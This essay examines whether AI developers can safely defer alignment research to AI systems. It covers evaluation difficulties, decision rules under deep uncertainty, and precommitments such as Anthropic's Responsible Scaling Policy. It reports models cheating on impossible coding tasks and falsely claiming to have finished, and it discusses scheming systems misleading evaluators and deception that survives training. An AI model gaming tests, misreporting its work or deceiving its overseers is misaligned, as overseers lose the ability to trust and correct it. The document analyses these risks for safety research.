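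Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but not about how to reach it. It suggests the judgment and ability of the top human experts in safety research as a working target. These experts disagree strongly with one another, but Redwood names four of them, including Soares, and thinks the judgment of any one would probably be good enough, though bad calls might make the work several times slower. It guesses, without experimental evidence, that after a good start the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month.

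A third possibility is to require the systems to pass specified tests. Clymer suggests removing a year of AI safety research from a model's training data and checking whether the model can rediscover the results. The developer would also use the systems for several months and try hard to make them misbehave. An advantage of such tests is that a developer can announce the pass mark beforehand, which is much harder to do for criteria such as "trustworthy" or "wise".

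But passing shows only that the systems can do what the tests cover. Redwood expects behavioural tests to give a useful signal without much assurance, because developers cannot safely try the real job even once. A trial run in which a system builds a smarter successor, for example, would carry the same risk that the developers want to measure. Tests are therefore better as evidence for one of the other two bars than as a separate bar.

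A system could also pass honestly and still fail at the job. One commenter on Clymer's post imagined putting a kind, well-behaved musician in charge of the economy. A disaster would not mean that the musician had been faking kindness. Clymer replied that developers must separately show that the systems have the necessary skills, and that developers can tell the systems not to do anything people would obviously dislike. The commenter pointed out that systems that follow instructions would still make almost all the decisions about their successors.

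### Can people recognize good alignment research?

All three bars require someone to judge the systems' research. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that AI systems could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none of them was scheming.

Some research tasks have clear answers. A proof is valid or not, and a program runs or crashes. In others, experts may disagree about whether the work is good, and their judgment may be systematically wrong. Alignment research has many tasks of this second kind because its central question is how a powerful system behaves when it could do serious harm, and nobody can safely measure that. Researchers have to study weaker models and artificial situations instead, then judge what the results imply.

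Human researchers make mistakes here too, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Developers train AI systems to win human approval, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Some will be unlike human errors, as when an AI system doing research gives a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. AI systems can also produce far more work than people have time to review, and may eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow.

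Models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. People can catch many such errors today because programs are easy to check.

Correct research can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model starts with even odds of scheming and that each of ten papers halves those odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one assumption about how models work, and there is still a 10% chance that it is false and the papers provide no evidence, the probability is about 5%, 50 times higher. AI systems with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

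Physicists once widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", and experiments eventually showed that they were wrong. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on experiments to correct their mistakes in the same way, because they may not discover that a safety assessment was overconfident until a misaligned system has been released.

### Training an AI to judge better than its trainers

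Yudkowsky put the problem to Clymer with a thought experiment. In 2020, the funder Open Philanthropy wants to train an AI to say honestly whether the funder's belief in "AGI in 2050" is groundless. It can train the AI only on its own writing, and whenever Open Philanthropy holds an essay contest about its mistakes, its judges give the prize to someone reassuring. Yudkowsky asked how approval from these judges could produce an AI with better judgment than theirs. He argued that machine learning can turn the ability to recognize a solution into the ability to produce one, but that the AI will learn to exploit any flaws in the judges. He thought his own institute would face the same problem.

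Clymer agreed that training models to say what people want to hear would fail. His alternative was to train an AI to imitate a good researcher, such as Yudkowsky, working for three months. Copies of that AI would build and check one that imitated six months of work, then twelve, and so on. Each step would be small, so the main danger at each would be an imitation that only pretended to be faithful.

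Twelve doublings would turn three months into about a thousand years. If each doubling had an independent 95% chance (an invented figure) of preserving what mattered, the chance that all twelve did would be only about 54%. Clymer answers this kind of worry by arguing that faithful imitations would look for and repair such errors, so they need not accumulate.

Other commenters objected to the method itself. One argued that many short efforts cannot in general replace a long one, because some steps have to follow others, and said that the research group Ought had tried something similar without success. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably inefficient and said it was only an illustration. He expects most of the systems' ability to come instead from training on tasks with checkable answers, followed by some training on tasks that are hard to check. People would check whether a system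 changes its mind in response to evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable humans do, and then let it think for much longer than a human could.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train an AI to imitate him without the AI becoming dangerous. Clymer accepted that the AI might become dangerous by default, and said that preventing this was most of the problem left for people to solve. Another commenter asked what a developer should do after detecting deceptive reasoning, since training against it might only produce a better deceiver. Clymer suggested using one detection tool to check whether training against another had really worked. The commenter replied that developers mostly wouldn't know whether they had removed the deception or just the signs of it.

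Clymer's reply explains how an AI could end up with better views than its trainers, since people can often recognize good reasoning without knowing where it will lead. But it doesn't show that people could recognize good reasoning on the questions that matter most. That depends on whether good reasoning about questions people can check carries over to those they can't.

### How much can people check?

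Carlsmith is more hopeful because he distinguishes between kinds of alignment research. Some of it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. Much of it resembles ordinary experimental science, where people have a good record of telling strong work from weak. He worries most about conceptual research, such as new theories of how AI might fail, where people can evaluate an idea only by thinking and arguing about it. This method has not produced much agreement in philosophy and politics.

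He would automate the experimental research first, then use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. One idea is to keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields, who cannot judge string theory well, would then try to reach the same results with the model's help. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. Or they could train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, to estimate how it might do on problems people cannot check.

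People can also evaluate work by how it was produced. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one so consistent. Similarly, people with good evidence that an AI was honestly trying to help could put more trust in its research when that research was hard to follow. A scheming AI would undermine this kind of evaluation, because it could deliberately mislead people about how it works.

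These experiments would measure, but not remove, the danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe, and some could start now. Carlsmith accepts that even a safety case for the first AI researchers would be partly conceptual, since someone has to combine the evidence into a judgment of the overall risk. He hopes people could do this part without much AI help, but Bowkis and colleagues see it as one of the most likely places for an undetected error.

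Future AI systems may also speed up capabilities research more than safety research. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that capabilities research may be easier to automate, because developers can eventually judge its success by revenue and can usually try again after a failure. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a forum post, adds that a company can use the same AI research assistant for both. If the assistant doubles the speed of safety research and triples the speed of everything else, safety researchers have less time to finish than before.

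### How much research do AI systems already do?

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score also rose, from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

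None of this shows that deference would be safe, because Claude did the work under human supervision, which deference would remove. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so any blind spot they share with the models doing the research could affect it. And it measures how much of the work Claude led, which a developer could increase just by supervising less.

Whether a plan can leave its hardest part to future AI systems also depends on what kind of work those systems do well. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain due to help from AI. These are the tasks people can check most easily, so success at them is weak evidence that Claude could judge a safety case for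 its successor. Outsiders would also struggle to examine the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Measuring how well people oversee AI agents would be more relevant than measuring how much work they delegate to them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking oversight alongside the share of research the agents do and the use of computing power. If the agents' share of research rose while people caught fewer of the agents' mistakes, the company would be drifting into deference without having decided to defer.

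Anthropic does not claim to be ready for that decision. The Decoder, in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, reports the company's warning that if AI systems fully took over their own improvement, occasional misalignment could compound, becoming more common and harder to understand until people could no longer control the systems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that given the uncertainties about alignment, developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight.

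## Which decision rule applies when the probabilities are unknown?

A developer considering handing its research over to AI systems would like to know how likely those systems are to be misaligned. Nobody can measure this, because no such handover has happened. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown, but these rules can lead to different decisions about the same plan. A developer that relies on one of them therefore has to justify the rule as well as the plan.

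### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. A roulette player faces risk, because anyone can calculate the odds. John Maynard Keynes's examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "Knightian uncertainty" for situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give their probabilities. If they cannot even list the outcomes, they face ignorance. Sunstein also describes an intermediate case, bounded uncertainty, in which experts might agree that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 10% but have no basis for a more exact figure.

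Deep uncertainty is broader than not knowing the probabilities. In their RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the term when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. All three problems arise in alignment. Yudkowsky and Marks disagree about how the world works, specifically how far lessons from weak AI systems apply to strong ones. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate probabilities. Bostrom and Haggstrom disagree about values, including how much future generations should count. As an example of deep uncertainty, *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* gives slowing down AI research, which might help prevent human extinction or might delay large improvements in millions of lives.

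### Four decision rules

Suppose a developer can proceed with its plan, delay it to do more safety research, or stop. Alignment might turn out to be easy or hard. The table gives an invented value for each result, from 0 for a catastrophe to 100 for the best outcome.

| Option | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 |
| Delay | 70 | 40 |
| Stop | 45 | 45 |

When people know the probabilities, the usual rule is to maximize expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by probability. If alignment has a 90% chance of being easy, proceeding is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0, or 90. Delaying is worth 67 and stopping is worth 45, so the developer should proceed. More generally, if p is the probability that alignment is easy, proceeding is better than delaying if:

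100p > 70p + 40(1 − p)

Proceeding is best if p is above 4/7 (about 57%), delaying is best if p is between 1/6 and 4/7, and stopping is best if p is below 1/6.

A developer that follows maximin chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, traces the modern version of this idea to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945. The worst results here are 0 for proceeding, 40 for delaying and 45 for stopping, so the developer stops. Maximin needs no probabilities, but it ignores all results except the worst ones, so the developer would still stop if proceeding were worth a million when alignment was easy.

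Minimax regret, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, takes missed opportunities into account. Regret is the difference between the best payoff available in a given state of the world and the payoff of the option chosen:

Regret = best available payoff in that state − payoff of the chosen option

The developer works out the largest regret that each option could cause and chooses the option for which this is smallest.

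| Option | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Delay | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Stop | 55 | 0 | 55 |

Under this rule, the developer delays. Lempert and colleagues think regret is attractive because it helps people make choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. But they also list flaws that Savage identified. One is that when a group uses the rule, an opinion has the same influence whether one person holds it or a hundred do.

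The result can also depend on an option the developer would reject. Suppose the developer could also rush, for a payoff of 120 if alignment is easy and −50 if it is hard. Rushing has a largest regret of 95, so the developer rejects it. But the best payoff in the easy case is now 120, which increases the largest regret from delaying from 30 to 50. The largest regret from proceeding stays at 45, so the developer now proceeds instead of delaying.

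Someone who satisfices looks for an option that is good enough, rather than the best one. Ben-Haim credits the idea to Herbert Simon's 1956 work. If the developer requires a payoff of at least 40 whatever happens, delaying and stopping both pass, and the developer needs another reason to choose between them. A risk threshold is a requirement of this kind.

### Who chooses the scenarios?

Most developers' arguments for proceeding involve a rival, which the table leaves out. The table could include a third state of the world, in which a reckless rival wins if others hold back. In that state, proceeding would be worth 60, delaying 10 and stopping 0.

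| Option | Easy | Hard | Reckless rival | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 45 |
| Delay | 70 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Stop | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Adding the state with a reckless rival changes maximin's recommendation from stopping to delaying, and minimax regret's from delaying to proceeding. The original payoffs are unchanged, and nobody has shown that the new state is likely. A developer that wants to proceed therefore has an incentive to include the rival, and a critic has one to leave it out.

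Adding an unlikely state has much less effect on a decision based on expected value, because the state is weighted by its probability. With only the first two states, proceeding is better than delaying as long as the chance that alignment is hard is below about 42.9%. Adding the rival state with a 1% chance raises that limit to about 43.1%, and adding it with a 20% chance raises it to about 49%.

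If those probabilities are set by treating every state as equally likely, the choice can depend on how the states are divided. With two states, delaying has the highest expected value, at 55. But if the easy state is split into "easy with today's methods" and "easy with slightly better methods", with the same payoffs, each of the three states has a one-third chance, and proceeding is worth about 67 and delaying 60. Sunstein calls this approach, known as the principle of insufficient reason, "essentially arbitrary", because ignorance is no more a reason to think that outcomes are equally likely than to think anything else.

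The choice of scenarios matters in a real proposal too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a treaty to stop work that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence, in connection with Yudkowsky and Soares's book. If governments wrongly continue this work, the listed consequence is human extinction. If they wrongly halt it, a country could lose the benefits of frontier AI and fall behind countries that do not sign or comply.

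On that list, maximin favours the treaty. But a country that refuses to sign could also build a superintelligence that kills everyone. Adding that outcome to the list would give both choices the same worst case, so maximin would no longer favour either. The argument for the treaty would then depend on how much it reduced the probability of extinction, which maximin ignores.

### Robust decision making

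Lempert and colleagues point out that any choice of three or four scenarios is ultimately arbitrary. Their method, robust decision making, instead uses a computer to test plans under hundreds to millions of combinations of assumptions. It aims to find a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, and by the standards of people with different values.

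Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe the method as a cycle with four steps:

1. The people involved define their goals, the plans they are considering and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to calculate how each plan would perform under many combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the plan's failures from its successes.
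4. The decision-makers compare the costs and benefits of protecting the plan against those conditions. They can then choose a plan or go back and revise it.

Here analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail, whereas they usually predict the future first and then recommend the best response.

RAND used the method to test a Southern California water agency's long-term plan, which had not considered climate change. In about 120 of 200 cases, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. The main cause was three conditions occurring together: at least 10% less rain and snow, a drop of at least 3% in the amount of water soaking into underground reserves, and a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imported water. Otherwise, the plan generally did well.

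The agency could therefore prepare for a specific danger without agreeing on how likely it was. The number of expensive cases fell to about 30 if the agency checked every five years whether supply was keeping up with demand and acted when the gap grew too large. It eventually chose a version with more recycling and water storage, which reduced the number to 25.

The method can also reveal that a conclusion depends on a single assumption. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions in thousands of combinations and found that the agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion at almost any other level of compensation.

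A developer could test an alignment plan in the same way. Take the invented example of ten generations of AI systems again, and suppose that the developer requires at least a 90% chance of avoiding disaster but does not know how common flaws are or how often its staff will catch them. The table gives the chance of avoiding disaster under nine sets of assumptions:

| Chance of a flaw in each generation | Staff catch 50% of flaws | Staff catch 90% | Staff catch 99% |
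|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 35% | 82% | 98% |
| 50% | 6% | 60% | 95% |

The plan meets the requirement in four of the nine cases. Nobody has said how likely each case is, so this does not mean the plan has a four-in-nine chance of being good enough. If staff catch 99% of flaws, the plan passes even when half of all generations are flawed, but if they catch only half of the flaws, it fails even when flaws are rare. People who disagree about how hard alignment is could therefore agree that detection should be investigated first.

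The developer could also make the plan adaptive by measuring the detection rate before each generation and stopping if it is below 99%. If the measurements were accurate, this rule would stop the plan before completion in all five failing cases. It would also stop the plan in one case that would have passed, where flaws are rare and staff catch 90% of them. The developer would have to decide whether the extra protection was worth that loss.

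Lempert and colleagues warn in their 2003 study that the method is most vulnerable when the scenarios are not diverse enough. They would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out an important one. The table for the alignment plan has this weakness, because the flaws are independent in every case. Adding more values for the two unknowns would not show what happens if all the tests share a blind spot, so someone has to think of that possibility and add it to the model.

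### How wrong can the estimates be?

Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for situations in which people have an estimate but don't know how large its error could be. The name refers to the gap between what people know and what they would need to know. Instead of finding the option with the best predicted result, a decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable result and calculates how wrong the estimate can be before an option falls short of it. In symbols, the robustness of an option is:

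robustness = the largest α for which every case within a distance α of the estimate gives an acceptable result

In the original payoff table, the only states are easy and hard, and we assume an estimated 90% chance that alignment is easy. If the developer requires an expected value of at least 50, proceeding is acceptable as long as the true chance that alignment is easy is at least 50%, so the estimate can be 40 percentage points too high. Delaying is acceptable down to about 33%, so the estimate can be about 57 points too high. The next table repeats the calculation for other requirements.

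| Required expected value | Error that Proceed can tolerate | Error that Delay can tolerate | Error that Stop can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 points | 73 points | Any error |
| 50 | 40 points | 57 points | Fails even if the estimate is right |
| 65 | 25 points | 7 points | Fails even if the estimate is right |

The most robust option depends on what the developer needs. Stopping is most robust if 45 is enough, delaying if the requirement is between 45 and about 57, and proceeding if it is higher. Ben-Haim calls this change in ranking "preference reversal" and considers it a general feature of decisions under uncertainty. A company that regards anything short of rapid progress as failure will find the risky option robust, so it has to defend its requirement before it can appeal to robustness.

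He also argues that a robust choice is often the one most likely to succeed, even though the decision-maker never calculates that likelihood. If keeping an existing technology is certain to produce an acceptable result, a promising new technology cannot be more likely to succeed, whatever its probabilities. The argument is weaker for a decision to stop building AI, because stopping does not guarantee an acceptable result when there is a reckless rival.

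Info-gap analysis can show that a reassuring estimate is fragile. Suppose the developer of the ten-generation plan estimates a 20% chance of a flaw in each generation and a 90% detection rate, and now requires only an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. The plan passes, but it would fail if the detection rate were below about 89%. Tests with planted flaws are unlikely to measure that rate to within one percentage point.

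The main criticism of info-gap analysis is that it works outwards from an estimate that may be badly wrong. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, argues that it measures robustness only in the neighbourhood of the estimate and is "utterly unsuitable" when the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast. For example, on a map of everything that might be true, with the developer's estimate at the centre, plan A could fail only in a small area near the centre, while plan B fails everywhere except near the centre. Info-gap analysis would rate plan B as more robust, although plan A would work in far more of the possible worlds.

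Ben-Haim replies that people can be confident in an option over a wide range if it can tolerate a large error, and that deciding whether the error is large is a matter of judgment. This is reasonable when the analyst has some idea of how large errors tend to be, but that is partly what the analyst is supposed not to know. A critical website, *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, quotes a similar complaint from Hayes and colleagues (2013), who say that users of the theory bring in ideas of plausibility that conflict with its core premise.

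Researchers also dispute whether the method is new. Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, argues that info-gap's robustness model is a simple case of Wald's maximin. Ben-Haim distinguishes the two by the information they need. A worst-case analysis requires a meaningful worst case, while info-gap analysis can begin when nobody knows which extreme outcomes are possible. Even if Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, a developer can learn something by calculating how much error its plan can tolerate. The calculation is better at exposing a fragile plan than at certifying a sound one, because a small error that ruins the plan is a problem however wide the range of possible errors is.

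### When does precaution make sense?

Under the precautionary principle, roughly, people should act against a serious threat without waiting for proof that it will cause harm. Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, grants that spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster can make sense. But he objects that every option carries risks, so a principle that forbids all of them forbids every step, including doing nothing. In the payoff table with the reckless rival, proceeding leads to catastrophe if alignment is hard, and stopping leads to catastrophe if the rival is real. If a result of 10 also counts as catastrophic, the principle rules out delaying too, leaving the developer with no options.

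The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to avoid this problem in 2006 by limiting the principle to the conditions under which John Rawls had defended maximin. In his introductory example, you choose between a gamble that either pays $100 or gets you shot and one that either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it is sensible to give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot.

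As Sunstein explains, Gardiner recommends precaution when:

- people have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have results that they can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. Hopster, who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, writes that all scholars working on precaution seem to agree on this. The requirement excludes far-fetched disasters, but people then have to judge probability roughly to decide which threats are realistic enough to count.

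Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops could meet his conditions, and others have made similar arguments about nuclear power. Sunstein says the examples of modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date, and he takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to specific technologies. *There is no core to precaution* uses examples from navigation to make the more basic objection that no single rule captures the many things people do to be careful.

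AI seems to meet the condition about unacceptable results, and perhaps the one about unreliable probabilities. An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits a precautionary strategy based on maximin. On this view, if a regulation would reduce a meaningful risk of catastrophe, governments should not wait to adopt it until they can quantify its costs and benefits.

The condition about gains is much harder to meet. Bostrom's case for superintelligence depends on the lives it might save, and many developers expect large benefits from less powerful systems. Sunstein thinks eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". In the original payoff table, stopping guarantees 45 and proceeding could bring 100. Gardiner's argument for stopping applies only if the decision-maker cares little about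 that difference, so someone who thinks it represents millions of lives needs another argument for stopping.

Sunstein would replace the condition by asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. The answers let people roughly weigh the benefits of a precaution against the losses without knowing probabilities. This also guards against spending everything on one fear. If a society faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and spends heavily to prevent the first few, it may have nothing left for other serious harms that are very likely to happen.

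In *Laws of Fear*, Cass Sunstein calls maximin an appealing rule under uncertainty, particularly for extremely bad outcomes. *'We simply do not know'* concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if it would be imprudent to wait and learn more, and gives AI as one example. For a developer, this supports taking expensive precautions while continuing to work. It supports stopping only if the benefits lost would be small compared with the danger avoided.

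New evidence can affect a developer's caution differently depending on the reason for it. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes between ambiguity aversion, where people assume unfavourable probabilities because they have no precise ones, and risk avoidance, where they give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities. A reliable estimate of a 1% risk could remove the reason for caution if it came only from ambiguity aversion, but a developer who avoids risk might still refuse to proceed.

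### Why not use the best guess?

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that a developer can always use a probability, even if it is only a guess. Sunstein quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who rejected Knight's distinction because we can treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". Their choices reveal these probabilities. If a developer wants the highest expected payoff in the original table and chooses to delay, it is acting as if alignment has between a 1/6 and a 4/7 chance of being easy. On this view, a developer that refuses to state a probability is still relying on one, but critics can't see it.

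Savage also came to prefer this approach. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" methods of statisticians who define probability by frequency. He wrote that careful study of those statisticians' own theory leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities.

Sunstein accepts that choices reveal subjective probabilities, but he does not accept that this eliminates uncertainty. Someone could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strange noises, but that would not mean the dogs know the odds. The philosopher Jon Elster made a related point about the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. A political scientist could give a number if asked, but nobody would act on it. Sunstein doubts that Bayesians have any basis for saying whether the chance that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years is 10%,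 20%, 40% or 60%.

This is a good objection to treating a guess as a measurement, but a weaker argument for ignoring probabilities. People often know enough to exclude part of the range, and Sunstein himself thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. With the original payoffs, if the experts' estimates of the probability that alignment is easy run from 60% to 95%, proceeding has the highest expected value at every estimate. If they run from 20% to 50%, delaying does. The experts have to settle their disagreement only if their estimates fall on both sides of 57%. Lempert and colleagues use probabilities in a similar way. They think probabilities are most useful late in an analysis, when few important uncertainties remain, and that analysts should ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion.

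Such a range is less helpful when one outcome is far worse than the others. The original table gives catastrophe a value of 0, only 45 points below stopping. If catastrophe means human extinction, many people would value it much lower. If the payoff for proceeding when alignment is hard were −10,000 instead of 0, proceeding would be better than delaying only when the chance that alignment is easy was above about 99.7%. Experts whose estimates ranged from 95% to 99.9% would all be optimists but would still disagree about whether to proceed. To settle the disagreement, they would have to distinguish a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from a 0.5% chance, with no past cases to guide them.

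## Do standards set in advance hold when they become costly?

A developer that waits until its model is finished can pick whichever decision rule, baseline or set of scenarios allows it to proceed. It can guard against this by committing in advance to a standard and to what it will do if a model falls short, which economists call precommitment. Anthropic and OpenAI both published such commitments in 2023, and in 2026 both had to decide what to do when keeping them required large sacrifices.

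### Why bind yourself in advance?

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release, because he trusts his current judgment more than the judgment he will have once he hears the song.

A developer has similar reasons to distrust its later decisions. By the time a model is ready, investors expect revenue from it, rivals may be about to release their own, and the people assessing it have colleagues who spent months building it. People who write the rule earlier, before they know which model it will stop, face less of this pressure. A public rule also lets employees, regulators and rivals plan around what the company will do.

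But people who write a rule early also know less. They may rely on a test that turns out to be uninformative, as Anthropic's quick biology tests did, or miss a danger. Whether a rule's mistakes delay safe models or release dangerous ones can matter more than how many mistakes it makes. In an invented example, a rule written two years in advance is wrong about 40% of models, and decisions made at the last moment, under pressure, are wrong about 10%. The rule's mistakes all delay safe models, which does 1 unit of harm each time, while the late mistakes all release dangerous ones, which does 10. The average harm per model is 0.4 units for the rule and 1 for the late decisions, so the rule is better even though it is wrong four times as often.

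Suppose that a quarter of the rule's mistakes release dangerous models because its tests are out of date. Its average loss rises to 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.3, and the late decision is better. A developer can keep some of the advantages of both approaches by treating the early rule as a minimum that it may later tighten but not loosen.

A company that writes its own policy can usually rewrite it, so the policy is binding only to the extent that breaking or changing it would hurt the company, for example by losing the trust of employees, customers or lawmakers.

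### When an honest finding would mean stopping

A severe penalty can weaken a rule by pressuring people to conclude that the rule hasn't been triggered. Karnofsky felt this pressure at Anthropic when declaring a threshold crossed could have forced a pause. Suppose staff with nothing at stake would declare a threshold crossed once they thought it more than 50% likely. If the declaration meant stopping work for a year, they might want to be 90% sure. They would then let work continue on a model that was 70% likely to have crossed the threshold, even though everyone had been reasonable and honest and had followed the rule.

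Anthropic's answer was to remove the penalty. Another is to change the trigger so that a developer must act whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous ability. It would then have to act on the model with a 70% chance of having the ability, and even on one with a 20% chance. Staff may still feel pressure to say they can rule the ability out, but they would need much better evidence to say so. OpenAI used a trigger of this kind in August 2026.

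### Anthropic's promise and its escape clauses

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the AI governance research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund trace what happened to this promise.

The promise always had an exception. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with defence. The second version of the policy made the exception much easier to use. Anthropic could reduce its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, so ordinary competition could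 be enough to release Anthropic from its promise. If it did reduce them, it would have to press the US government to regulate the danger.

Anthropic never publicly used the exception. The policy did affect its conduct while the burden was moderate, as its precautionary biological safeguards of May 2025 show. But on 24 February 2026, version 3.0 removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic mainly cited the collective-action argument and the incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

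The new version also starts from a lower level of safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic previously started from demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it promises more only if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic moved protection against states stealing a model's weights from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as an unconditional commitment.

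Anthropic replaced the old promise with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company says missing a goal would "reflect poorly" on it, but does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They compare three choices. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which in its own view would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

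This is a strong argument if Anthropic would never have paused. But a promise can be useful even if a company will probably break it. As Williams and Freund note, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously. A Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends going ahead would not get the same reaction. Williams and Freund were less troubled by losing these benefits because they had already thought a pause unlikely.

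They also worry that other companies will copy the withdrawal but not the new reports. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by then. They suggest promises that would be easier to keep, such as a minimum number of staff working on the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability level. A promise like this cannot contain a catastrophic risk by itself, but a company under pressure has less reason to abandon it.

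### Rewriting the threshold

Anthropic changed both the thresholds and what it had to do when a model reached them. Its earlier policy had two thresholds for automated AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic then had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A model reached the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, which Anthropic interpreted as two years of progress in one.

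Version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold and kept the two-years-in-one test. It also turned the duty to make a strong argument for safety at that point into a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic made this change in the same month it said that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the lower threshold was getting harder.

Precommitment is supposed to prevent this kind of change, in which a company moves a limit just as it is reaching it. An innocent explanation is also possible, because a model might do everything a junior researcher does without making a catastrophe likely, and Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 anyway. But Anthropic could have kept the old threshold, declared it crossed and explained why the risk was still low. That would have given readers a record of one fixed test over time.

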